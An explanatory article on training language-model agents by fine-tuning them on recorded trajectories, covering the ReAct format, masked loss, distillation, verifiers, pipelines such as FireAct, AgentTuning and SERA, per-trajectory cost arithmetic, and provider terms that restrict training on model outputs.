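# Fine-Tuning Language-Model Agents on Their Own Trajectories Instead of GPT-4's

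## What an agent trajectory is and how a model is trained on one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. A language agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls tools or acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next move. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program picks the tool call out of that text, runs it and puts the result into the model's next prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

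In 2023 most language models performed badly as agents because their developers had not built them for it. One remedy is to fine-tune a model on trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a model's thoughts, its actions and the observations it got back during one attempt at a task. Developers often had GPT-4 write the trajectories, as Chen, Shu and colleagues did in *FireAct* (2023).

GPT-4 is a closed model, so outsiders can use it only through its owner's service, and every trajectory it generates costs them money. In *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the spread of pipelines in which open models make their own training data to GPT-4's high price. Providers have also long forbidden customers to train competing models on what the service returns, as the AI newsletter Interconnects points out in *How much does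 distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The question is whether a model can learn to act from trajectories it produced itself, and how much of the cost and dependence on the provider that would remove.

### A trajectory in the ReAct format

Many later papers use the trajectory layout from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Many earlier language agents wrote only action commands, but *ReAct* lets the model write thoughts as well. A thought adds text to the context from which the model chooses its next action, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. The paper's question-answering agent used Wikipedia and had three actions: *search* returns the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* finds the next sentence that contains a given string, and *finish* submits an answer.

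One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. It mentions a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom the show's creator, Matt Groening, named him after. Here is the trajectory with its wording condensed:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The song is beside the point; find out where Milhouse's name comes from | Search[Milhouse] | A recurring *Simpsons* character, voiced by Pamela Hayden and created by Groening |
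| 2 | The passage leaves out the namesake; look for the phrase "named after" | Lookup[named after] | The name comes from US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | That settles it: Richard Nixon | Finish[Richard Nixon] | (none) |

A person wrote this trajectory. Yao and colleagues put six such examples into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which produced trajectories in the same format for new questions. Adding thoughts to the actions improved results slightly on HotpotQA, from 25.7% of answers right to 27.4%. The gain was much larger on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the share of episodes in which the agent bought a fully suitable product rose from 30.1% to 40.0%.

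They then fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in the right answer. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method tried on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method tried on PaLM-540B. This was a preliminary experiment on one dataset, but nearly all later work on agent fine-tuning follows the same outline.

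### What the training minimizes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens of example outputs. For an agent, the example is a whole trajectory laid out as one long text. Call its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $M$ be the positions of the tokens that the agent wrote, which are its thoughts and actions. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}),$$

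where $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $i$ after reading everything recorded before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the training signal is strongest where the recorded token was least expected. *ACC* (2026) writes the loss as this plain sum. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains a web-searching agent, divides it by the number of tokens in $M$, which keeps long trajectories from dominating.

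$M$ excludes observations. The two Wikipedia passages in the Milhouse trajectory stay in the text, and the model reads them when it predicts the next thought, but their tokens add nothing to the loss. Practitioners call this masking, and they do it because a working agent never has to write an observation. The search engine or the terminal supplies it. Training on observations would teach the model to reproduce web pages, and could encourage it to make up search results instead of waiting for real ones. *WebDancer* masks observations to avoid interference from outside feedback, and cites earlier experiments in which masking improved performance and robustness.

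Masking is nearly universal, but how much it matters is not settled. Yao and colleagues did not mask, so their small PaLM models learned to predict observations too. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 command-line trajectories in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with the mask and one without. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4B model solved the task in 4.5% of attempts with the mask and 4.4% without. The 8B model did so in 9.2% of attempts with the mask and 7.9% without.

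The gap opened after Zhang and colleagues trained all the models with the same reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behavior more likely. The 4B model that had learned without the mask solved 7.2% of the tasks per attempt, compared with 5.6% for the masked version. At 8B, the unmasked version was still slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%), but over 16 attempts it solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once, against 23.6%. These are small differences on 89 tasks. Masking looks like a sound default when fine-tuning is the last stage of training, but a more doubtful one when reinforcement learning follows.

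Thoughts usually run much longer than actions, so they can take up most of the loss over the tokens in $M$. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, had a strong model rewrite the failed steps of a small web agent, and found that the corrected action carried only a few percent of the loss on each rewrite. Most of the rest came from how the strong model phrased its reasoning. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies the usual loss only to actions and the points where reasoning ends, and uses a penalty to keep the thinking tokens close to what the original model would have written. Most pipelines still use the plain masked loss.

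Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many agent projects use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W_0 + BA$. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

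### Two meanings of distillation

People call it distillation when one model, the student, learns from trajectories written by another, the teacher. The word also has an older, narrower meaning, and the difference between the two determines what a developer can do with a closed teacher.

In the original sense, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot", and those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalizes which the bare label "BMW" leaves out. To bring the small probabilities into play, Hinton and colleagues computed them as

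$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and a higher temperature $T$ flattens the distribution. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's flattened probabilities.

At every token, a language model produces a probability distribution over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Suppose that in the Milhouse example, a teacher gave a 70% probability to starting its first search with "Milhouse" and 20% to starting it with the songwriter's name. The written trajectory contains only the word "Milhouse", but a student trained on both probabilities also learns that searching for the songwriter was a reasonable option.

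Closed services return the text of a trajectory and little else. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that access to token probabilities has been shrinking. OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only the top 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google provided token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for 3.0 Pro or later models. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude.

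That leaves the looser sense of distillation, which is fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard approach for teachers of this kind. When only the teacher's chosen token is available, the target distribution puts all its weight on that token, and van Duijn and colleagues show that the distillation loss then reduces to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Trajectory distillation from GPT-4 therefore uses the masked loss above on trajectories that GPT-4 generated, and the formula is the same when the student generates them itself.

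### Verifiers, success rates and rejection sampling

Agents often fail, so pipelines need a verifier to avoid training the model to imitate failures. The verifier decides whether a trajectory succeeded. It can be a known answer to compare with, a unit test that a program must pass, a reward that the environment computes, or another model acting as judge. Some verifiers check only the outcome, while others inspect the steps. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, a verifier for a weather assistant checks that the tool call is well formed, that its arguments fit the user's request, and that the final answer agrees with the returned forecast.

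An outcome check that requires an exact match with the dataset's answer will keep some bad training examples and discard quite a few good ones. Yao and colleagues read 50 of their agent's trajectories that were marked correct and 50 that were marked wrong. In 6% of those marked correct, the agent hallucinated reasoning or facts but still reached the right answer. In 29% of those marked wrong, the agent's answer was right but worded differently from the dataset's.

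The success rate, $p$, is the probability that one rollout (one run of a given model on a given task) succeeds. It depends on how strict the verifier is. The WebShop agent's purchases covered 66.6% of the desired attributes on average, but its success rate was only 40.0% because a product had to meet every requirement to count as a success. One success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, so at PaLM-540B's 27.4% success rate on HotpotQA, collecting 3,000 correct trajectories would take roughly 11,000 rollouts.

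Rejection sampling fine-tuning combines these parts. A model samples many trajectories, the verifier rejects some, and the developer fine-tunes on the rest with the masked loss. Van Duijn and colleagues describe STaR, a 2022 method that does this for reasoning problems using a model's own output. The model generates solutions, is trained on those that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. The same filter applies when a different model generates the trajectories. Ishmam and Marino begin by fine-tuning their student on a strong teacher's trajectories, keeping only those that earned the full reward.

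### Who writes the trajectory

The possible authors run from a person to the very model in training.

| Author of the trajectory | Example | Requires another company's service? | Self-synthesized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The Milhouse trajectory of Yao and colleagues | No | No |
| A closed teacher | GPT-4, in the work of Chen and colleagues | Yes | No |
| An open-weight teacher | DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the command-line data of Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
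| A larger model of the same family | PaLM-540B, for the smaller PaLM models of Yao and colleagues | Only if the larger model is closed | No |
| The model itself, or an earlier version of it | STaR, in the account of van Duijn and colleagues | No | Yes |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer who uses one as a teacher can read its full output probabilities, so both kinds of distillation are possible, and no owner can cut off access. But the developer still relies on a teacher that another organization paid to train. A larger model from the same family is also a separate teacher. PaLM-8B, for example, learned from text produced by PaLM-540B, which it perhaps could not have produced itself.

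A trajectory counts as self-synthesized only if the model being trained wrote the tokens in $M$, so only the last row qualifies. Other authors use looser criteria. Du and colleagues, for example, include AdaSwitch under "self-exploration", although in that method a stronger model in the cloud corrects the errors of a small local one. Under the stricter test, those corrections come from a teacher. The test also covers only the trajectory. A model can write every thought and action in its training set while a closed model writes the tasks or judges the results, so each part of a pipeline such as AutoAct, which trains an agent on its own trajectories, still needs to be checked.

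Data sampled from the model in its current state is called on-policy. Besides cost, its advantage is that the model trains on the kinds of situations it gets into itself. A model trained on GPT-4's trajectories learns from situations GPT-4 got into, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this mismatch compounds over long trajectories. Ishmam and Marino, who kept a strong external teacher for their web agents, object that a model needs some successes before it can learn from them, and a 4-billion-parameter model typically isn't capable enough to produce them on realistic web tasks.

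## Training agents on GPT-4's trajectories: method, gains and price

In 2023, Chen and colleagues introduced FireAct, the basic method for training agents on GPT-4's trajectories. Later pipelines are mostly larger versions of it.

### FireAct step by step

GPT-4 tried to answer questions from a random sample of 2,000 HotpotQA training questions. Its prompt included a few worked examples in the ReAct format, and its only tool was a Google search that returned a single short result. A trajectory counted as a success when its final answer matched the dataset's. With some human checking, 500 successes were kept and used to fine-tune smaller models. GPT-4 answered 42.0% of the test questions correctly with this kind of prompting, and at that rate 500 successes would take about 1,200 rollouts.

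The fine-tuned models then answered 500 new questions with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | Prompted with ReAct | Fine-tuned on 500 GPT-4 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | (not fine-tuned) |

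The standard errors are about two points, so most of these gains are much larger than the noise. The fine-tuned 13B Llama beat GPT-3.5 under every prompting method tested, but no fine-tuned model matched GPT-4 running as a ReAct agent. GPT-4 scored even higher, 45.0%, when it reasoned from memory without searching, so HotpotQA was a fairly weak test of tool use.

Fine-tuning also made the agents faster. Prompted GPT-3.5 took 9.0 seconds per question and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 took 2.7, because the fine-tuned model didn't have to reread worked examples in its prompt at every step. OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for the fine-tuned model, but the cost per question still fell slightly, from $0.0026 to $0.0022. Fine-tuning also made the agent less sensitive to a faulty search tool. When the search returned "None" half the time, the prompted agent's score fell by a third, to 20.8%, and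 the fine-tuned agent's by a seventh, to 33.6%.

The number of trajectories mattered most for the open models. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 to reach about 35%. The Llama models couldn't learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 and only began to get reasonable scores with 500, and most of them improved again with 1,000. A developer with an open model therefore had to pay for several hundred successful GPT-4 trajectories before seeing any benefit. Cheaper training also led to lower scores. Llama-2-7B reached 26.2% with LoRA on one consumer graphics card, but 30.2% with full fine-tuning on four data-center GPUs.

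Fine-tuning on HotpotQA helped GPT-3.5 slightly on Bamboogle, a set of 125 similar questions, where it scored 44.0% against 40.8% with prompting alone. It hardly helped with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Adding GPT-4 trajectories for those two formats left the HotpotQA score at 39.2%. Varying how GPT-4 solved the problems helped more. Adding trajectories in which GPT-4 answered by reasoning alone, without search, raised accuracy on the yes/no set StrategyQA from 55.5% to 72.9%.

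### From one task to many

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AGENTTUNING*, tested whether training on trajectories from several tasks would make a model a better agent in general. The six tasks were household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, steps on real websites from the Mind2Web dataset, questions about a knowledge graph, operating-system commands, and database queries. GPT-4 generated most of the trajectories, but the researchers used GPT-3.5 for part of Mind2Web to stay within budget.

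GPT-4 also wrote the operating-system tasks, because no training set existed for them. It gave each task a reference solution and a script for comparing answers, and a second copy of GPT-4 then tried to solve them. For some of the database trajectories, Zeng and colleagues ran a query already known to be correct and asked GPT-4 to fill in the thoughts that might have led to it.

They then kept only trajectories with full reward, except on Mind2Web, where a reward of two thirds was enough. From 35,341 task instructions they ended up with 1,866 trajectories, a yield of 5.3%. The yield is 14.6% without Mind2Web, which supplied 23,378 of the instructions but only 122 of the trajectories. Even 14.6% probably understates how often GPT-4 succeeded. On ALFWorld, it solved 78% of the test tasks, but only 35% of the ALFWorld training instructions ended up with a trajectory in the dataset.

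Filtering the trajectories raised the trained model's scores. Zeng and colleagues scaled each task's score so that the average across the models they compared was 1. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the filtered trajectories scored 1.96 on the six training tasks, and one trained on unfiltered trajectories scored 1.34. On six tasks that the training data didn't cover, the two models scored 0.65 and 0.47, respectively.

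The final models were trained on a mix of one part trajectories, fewer than 2,000 in total, and four parts ordinary chat data. On the unseen tasks, the 7B model rose from 0.38 to 0.67, the 13B model from 0.49 to 0.78, and the 70B model from 0.51 to 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. In a control experiment with only the chat data, the 7B model scored 0.64 and the 13B model 0.81, so the trajectories added almost nothing at those sizes. The 70B model scored 0.98 with only the chat data, so the trajectories did help there. With only the trajectories, the 7B model fell to 0.09. The evidence that GPT-4's trajectories taught a general skill therefore comes only from the 70B model. The chat data also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the control was a form of distillation.

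*AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) blamed the small size of such datasets on the method. If GPT-4 fails most tasks, a bigger dataset means paying for many more failures. Discarding the failures also skews the data toward tasks that were easy for GPT-4, so the student is tested on harder tasks than it was trained on.

They collected 51,287 trajectories over 16 tasks by relying less on GPT-4's success. For some tasks, when GPT-4 failed, they showed it the failed attempt and the right answer, asked for a new trajectory, and ran the new actions to check them. In two household simulators, a search algorithm with access to the simulator's internal state found the right actions. Where a dataset came with published solutions, a GPT model only rewrote them as agent actions. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the thoughts afterwards, to explain actions already known to be correct.

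Going by the AgentBank paper's breakdown, at least half of the trajectories contain actions from a published solution or a search algorithm, and a quarter are only one step long, so AgentBank is only partly a record of GPT-4 acting. Writing thoughts in hindsight is cheap, but a thought written with knowledge of the answer can rely on information that an agent wouldn't yet have at that step.

The models trained on GPT-4's trajectories still improved. On five unseen tasks, Song and colleagues' 7B model averaged 29.5, compared with 21.9 for the AgentTuning model of the same size and 5.5 for the original Llama 2 chat model. Their 13B model averaged 35.5, compared with 23.3 for the 13B AgentTuning model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher, at 41.3 and 53.6.

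### The same recipe in 2026

Other models have long since replaced GPT-4 as the teacher, but the method hasn't changed much. In *MARATHONER*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for programming tasks that take hours. Their teacher was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. In each task, the agent starts from the repository as it was just before a real change and has to make that change from a description. The verifier runs the tests that came with the real change, along with the repository's older tests, and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. This produced 50,000 tasks for the fine-tuning stage. Another 3,000 harder tasks each combine five tasks, so the agent has to work through several repositories in one run.

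Kimi K3 tried the tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) so that the student wouldn't overfit to one set of tools. It succeeded 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 times, or 40,820 in all. If it tried every task once in each harness, it succeeded in about 26% of 159,000 rollouts.

After fine-tuning on these successes and then reinforcement learning on a further 8,000 tasks, the student's score rose from 27.3% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 43.8% to 77.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Kimi K3 scored 86.4% and 86.2%, respectively. The student's gains come partly from the reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of the teacher's trajectories alone. The selection step is the same as FireAct's.

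### What one kept trajectory costs

Since the developer pays for failures too, the cost of a kept trajectory is

$$\text{cost per kept trajectory} = \frac{c}{p},$$

where $c$ is the average cost of a rollout and $p$ is the success rate.

The formula applies when the developer tries a pool of tasks and keeps whatever succeeds. Getting one success for every task costs more. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%. Trying each task once costs $2c$ per success, but nine tenths of the successes come from the easy half, which is the difficulty bias that Song and colleagues describe. Repeating every task until it succeeds costs about $5.6c$ per success on average, nearly all of it spent on the hard half.

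*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate trajectories on real websites. GPT-4o looked at a homepage, proposed a vague task, and made the task more specific after each action. In one example, the task began as finding today's deals on Amazon and ended as buying a particular discounted router. GPT-4o then summarized what had happened as a task description, and another GPT-4o call judged whether the trajectory had achieved it. Fitting the task to the actions presumably raises the success rate, because the agent never has to do something the website doesn't offer.

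The pipeline produced 175,000 trajectories at $0.15 each, and 94,000 of them (54%) passed, which gives the reported cost of $0.28 per success. At those rates, 50,000 successes would take about 93,000 trajectories and cost $14,000. At AgentTuning's 5.3% yield, they would cost about $142,000.

Further filtering raised the cost per trajectory again. Pahuja and colleagues picked 40,000 trajectories for training, then removed those with more than two scrolling actions to keep the student from scrolling too much. That left about 30,000, so each trajectory used for training cost closer to $0.37 than $0.28.

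### Why long tasks cost disproportionately more

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the harness has to send it the whole history each time. Suppose every step adds $d$ tokens to the history. By call number $t$ the model has $(t-1)d$ old tokens to reread, and over $T$ calls the rereading adds up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\,d = \frac{d\,T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Twice as many steps means roughly four times as much rereading, although the amount of new text only doubles.

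In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 100 coding-agent trajectories from SWE-smith, an earlier dataset whose teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and rescaled them to a maximum length of 32,000 tokens. An average trajectory took 35 calls. The model wrote 7,700 tokens, the tools returned about 24,000, and the model reread 749,000 tokens of history, or 96% of all tokens billed.

Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means they store their processing of a recent history and charge less when the same text is sent again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Caching cut the price of rereading the history from $2.25 to $0.22 per trajectory, and the price of the whole rollout from about $2.44 to $0.41. Caching only works if the start of the history stays exactly the same. Some harnesses delete old tool results to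 keep the history short, and Shen and colleagues point out that this invalidates the cache.

Caching lowers the price per token, but the number of tokens reread still grows with the square of the number of steps. At the cached prices, a 70-step rollout would cost about $1.28, three times as much as a 35-step one. Longer rollouts also usually succeed less often. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the task, 70% of the 35-step rollouts would succeed but only 49% of the 70-step ones. Including the cost of failed rollouts, each 70-step trajectory kept would then cost more than four times as much as a 35-step one.

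### Cheaper ways to get a success

Because the success rate is in the denominator, raising it saves as much as lowering the price of a rollout. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSYNTH*, raise the success rate by building long tasks out of short ones. Their agent works on a simulated desktop computer, where GPT-4.1 plans and a second OpenAI model, computer-use-preview, determines where to click. The pipeline proposes a small task, carries it out, checks it, and proposes another that builds on the result. Once it has enough small tasks, it describes them together as one long task.

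Xie and colleagues compared chaining with asking for a long task directly and then attempting it. For the hardest tasks, the direct method produced a complete trajectory 11% of the time, compared with 52% for chaining. If rollouts cost the same under both methods, each success would cost just over a fifth as much with chaining. The finished tasks were still hard for an agent given only the overall description. One built on GPT-5.1 solved 62% of the single-step tasks but 14% of those with six parts. The method's weak point is that a language model checks the attempts from screenshots. People agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time, but it passed 12% of attempts that the researchers had altered to fail narrowly, for example by saving a file in a similar-looking folder.

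Another way is to repair a rollout before it fails. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates conversations in which an agent calls a series of tools. Two Gemini models plan the calls, and the open model Qwen3-235B writes the messages. The pipeline runs each tool call as soon as a model has written it. If a call fails, the model retries only that call and keeps the rest of the conversation. These retries raised the share of trajectories that passed the final checks from 54% to 89%, and repeating one call costs little compared with generating a whole conversation. Training on about 9,000 of these trajectories raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 22.1% to 30.4% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling.

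Shen and colleagues went furthest and asked whether the success check was needed at all. Coding pipelines usually plant a bug in a program, have the teacher fix it, and run the program's tests to see whether the fix worked. That requires a repository with good tests and a machine set up to run them. The method in *SERA* replaces the tests with a second rollout:

1. The pipeline picks a random function in a repository and tells the teacher, vaguely, that there is some kind of problem connected with it. The kind of problem comes from a list of 51. The teacher explores the code and makes a change, $P_1$.
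2. The teacher reads its own trajectory and writes a description of the change, in the style of a pull request.
3. In a fresh rollout the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change. The result is $P_2$.
4. The pipeline measures how many of the lines in the first change also appear in the second:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

A score of 1 means the second rollout reproduced the whole change, and a score of 0 means the two shared no changed lines. Shen and colleagues expected to use $r$ as a filter, but with up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on data with $r=0$ did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as those trained on data with $r=1$. If that holds, $p$ is effectively 1 and every rollout is usable.

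This result may differ from that of Zeng and colleagues, whose students got much worse without a filter, because the two experiments discard different things. AgentTuning's filter removed rollouts in which GPT-4 had failed a task with a known answer, whereas a SERA trajectory with $r=0$ may contain a good change that differs from the first one. Shen and colleagues also think that even a wrong change teaches the student to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and they expect that correctness may start to matter once the student has those skills. Each condition had only three training runs, so a modest benefit from filtering could have gone unnoticed.

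Qwen3-32B solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Training on trajectories from the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 50.5%, raised this to 46.6%. Training instead on trajectories from the stronger GLM-4.6, which scored 60.8%, raised it to 49.5%. The stronger teacher made little difference until the dataset was so large that adding more trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air no longer helped.

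### Measured costs

These figures all date from 2025 and 2026, and they don't all cover the same things.

| Data | Teacher | Cost per trajectory | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (Explorer) | GPT-4o | $0.15 per attempt, $0.28 per success | GPT-4o at every stage, from the task to the check | Pahuja and colleagues, 2025 |
| Desktop computer use (AgentSynth) | GPT-4.1 and computer-use-preview | $0.60 | A task of six chained parts, usually 40–60 steps | Xie and colleagues, 2025 |
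| Coding (SWE-smith) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.47 | One rollout ($0.41) and the writing of the task ($0.05) | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Coding (SERA) | GLM-4.6, through a paid service | $0.11 | One rollout | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Coding (SERA) | GLM-4.5-Air, through a paid service | $0.04 | One rollout | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Coding (SERA) | GLM model on rented GPUs | $0.13 | One rollout, at $2 per GPU-hour | Shen and colleagues, 2026 |

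Xie and colleagues cite two more web pipelines, AgentTrek at $0.55 and InSTA at $0.27. Human demonstrations cost more. Pahuja and colleagues put the human-made Mind2Web data at $0.85 per trajectory, for mostly short tasks. The gap is far wider for longer tasks. Xie and colleagues estimate that each task in OSWorld, a human-made set of desktop tasks, took 4.4 hours of labor, or $9 to $110 depending on wages.

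The coding rows are the most informative because Shen and colleagues applied the same token counts to every teacher. For the same 35 calls, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than eleven times as much as GLM-4.5-Air, although the two perform similarly on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5-Air was also the better teacher, as its students reached 38.5% with roughly 4,800 trajectories made by the SERA method, while Claude's reached 30.0%. Shen and colleagues partly attribute this to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning. When they removed the reasoning from a set of GLM trajectories, the student's score dropped from 41.0% to 23.0%. Closed services often hide that reasoning, so their trajectories can be less useful even when they cost more.

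Running an open-weight teacher on rented GPUs cost $0.13 per rollout, more than three times as much as calling GLM-4.5-Air through its provider's service but less than a third of the price of a Claude rollout. Developers pay more for the rented GPUs than for GLM-4.5-Air's service, but they don't depend on any model provider.

The SERA figures are probably too low for one common use of the method, training on second rollouts only, which is how the best SERA model was trained. The figures cover the cost of a single rollout, but each second rollout needs a first rollout to supply its task, so the teacher's cost for such a dataset is closer to double.

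### Compared with reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues also compare SERA with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. They count 960 H100 GPU-hours, or $1,920 at $2 an hour, for making the data and training the student to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, a reinforcement-learning project, reached the same score in 9,180 hours ($18,360). Another such project, SkyRL-Agent, reached 39.4% in 4,601 hours ($9,202). From a curve fitted to their own results, they estimate that SERA would reach SkyRL-Agent's score for $352, the basis for their claim of a 26-fold saving.

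All three projects started from Qwen3-32B, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Counting both rollouts for every trajectory would raise the $1,920 to roughly $3,300, still far below the cost of either reinforcement-learning run. But SERA learned from a teacher that already scored 50.5%, and the $1,920 excludes the cost of training that teacher. The two reinforcement-learning projects had to find solutions that their model couldn't reliably produce at the start. Shen and colleagues accept that a student can rarely get much beyond its teacher, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve a model that has no stronger teacher. SERA's method saves money for anyone who wants to catch up with an existing model, but its cost is little guide to the cost of overtaking one.

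### Is money still the obstacle?

For tasks of a few dozen steps, price is mostly no longer an obstacle to using a teacher's trajectories. At the prices in the table, 50,000 coding rollouts cost about $1,800 with GLM-4.5-Air, $5,700 with GLM-4.6 and $21,000 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A university group could afford the first two. In 2023, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues had to switch to a weaker teacher for part of a dataset that ended up with fewer than 2,000 trajectories.

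The teacher's share of the total cost has also fallen. Shen and colleagues put the cost of training the student at $0.056 per trajectory. The teacher's rollouts made up 79% of the total cost with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% with GLM-4.5-Air. With GLM-4.5-Air, training the student cost more than buying the data.

Long tasks make the method expensive again. Zhang and colleagues don't report what their Marathoner data cost, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Their finished student took an average of 426 steps on FrontierSWE, a set of very hard programming problems. Suppose a teacher's rollout has that many calls and its history grows evenly to 256,000 tokens, the length they used in training. The teacher then rereads about 55 million tokens, which costs $16 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cached price and $1.60 at GLM-4.5-Air's. If one rollout in four succeeds, 40,820 successes would cost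 about $2.6 million with Claude or $260,000 with GLM. Many of the Marathoner tasks were smaller than this, so the real cost was probably lower, but still more than a small research group could afford.

The costs of environments and checking are harder to estimate because published breakdowns mostly omit them. Shen and colleagues list tokens and GPU time, but not the machines on which the agent runs its commands. These costs depend on the kind of task. Explorer finished its collection in 50 hours with 60 parallel processes, or about one minute of browser time per attempt, and used other people's websites as its environment for free. Each Marathoner rollout needed its own sandbox with four processors and 10 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 often worked for hours. At two hours each, 159,000 rollouts would take almost 1.3 million processor-hours, not counting the tests.

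Tian and colleagues say they stopped at about 9,000 trajectories partly because running every tool call for real takes a lot of time and incurs high service fees. Engineering time adds to the expense. Shen and colleagues, who had three researchers and 32 GPUs, dropped test-based checking largely because a team of that size couldn't easily build and maintain it. Even without tests, they still had to put each of their 121 codebases in a container where an agent could work.

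A model that generates its own trajectories avoids the teacher's fee, but it still needs the same environments and, in most pipelines, the same checks. If it succeeds less often than the teacher would, it also has to use both more often for each trajectory it keeps.

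## What a developer depends on when the teacher is a closed model

A developer who can afford a closed teacher's rollouts still depends on the model's owner. The owner decides who may use the model, what they may do with the text it generates, how much of its reasoning they see, and how long it stays available. Owners tightened most of these conditions during 2026.

### Permission to train on the output

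A developer can own a trajectory without having the right to train on it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* gave customers ownership of everything the model wrote for them, but barred them from using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. The contract made two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organize data, as long as they didn't distribute those models, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. The second exception covers FireAct's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's trajectories. Neither exception covers the paper's Llama models, so permission to train those would depend on whether a small research model "competes" with OpenAI.

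OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from using its models to "generate, prepare, select, or supply" training material for models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's. The ban covers writing training tasks, grading answers and filtering trajectories. A developer whose model writes all its own trajectories would still break the rule by having an OpenAI model judge them, if the finished agent is meant as an alternative. The rule also applies to people who prepare data for someone else's model, and to outputs first collected for another purpose, such as an evaluation. Within these limits, customers may still use the models for research, software development and benchmarking, and individual contracts can allow more.

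Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing models. Google's terms for its Gemini API had a similar ban as of 2025.

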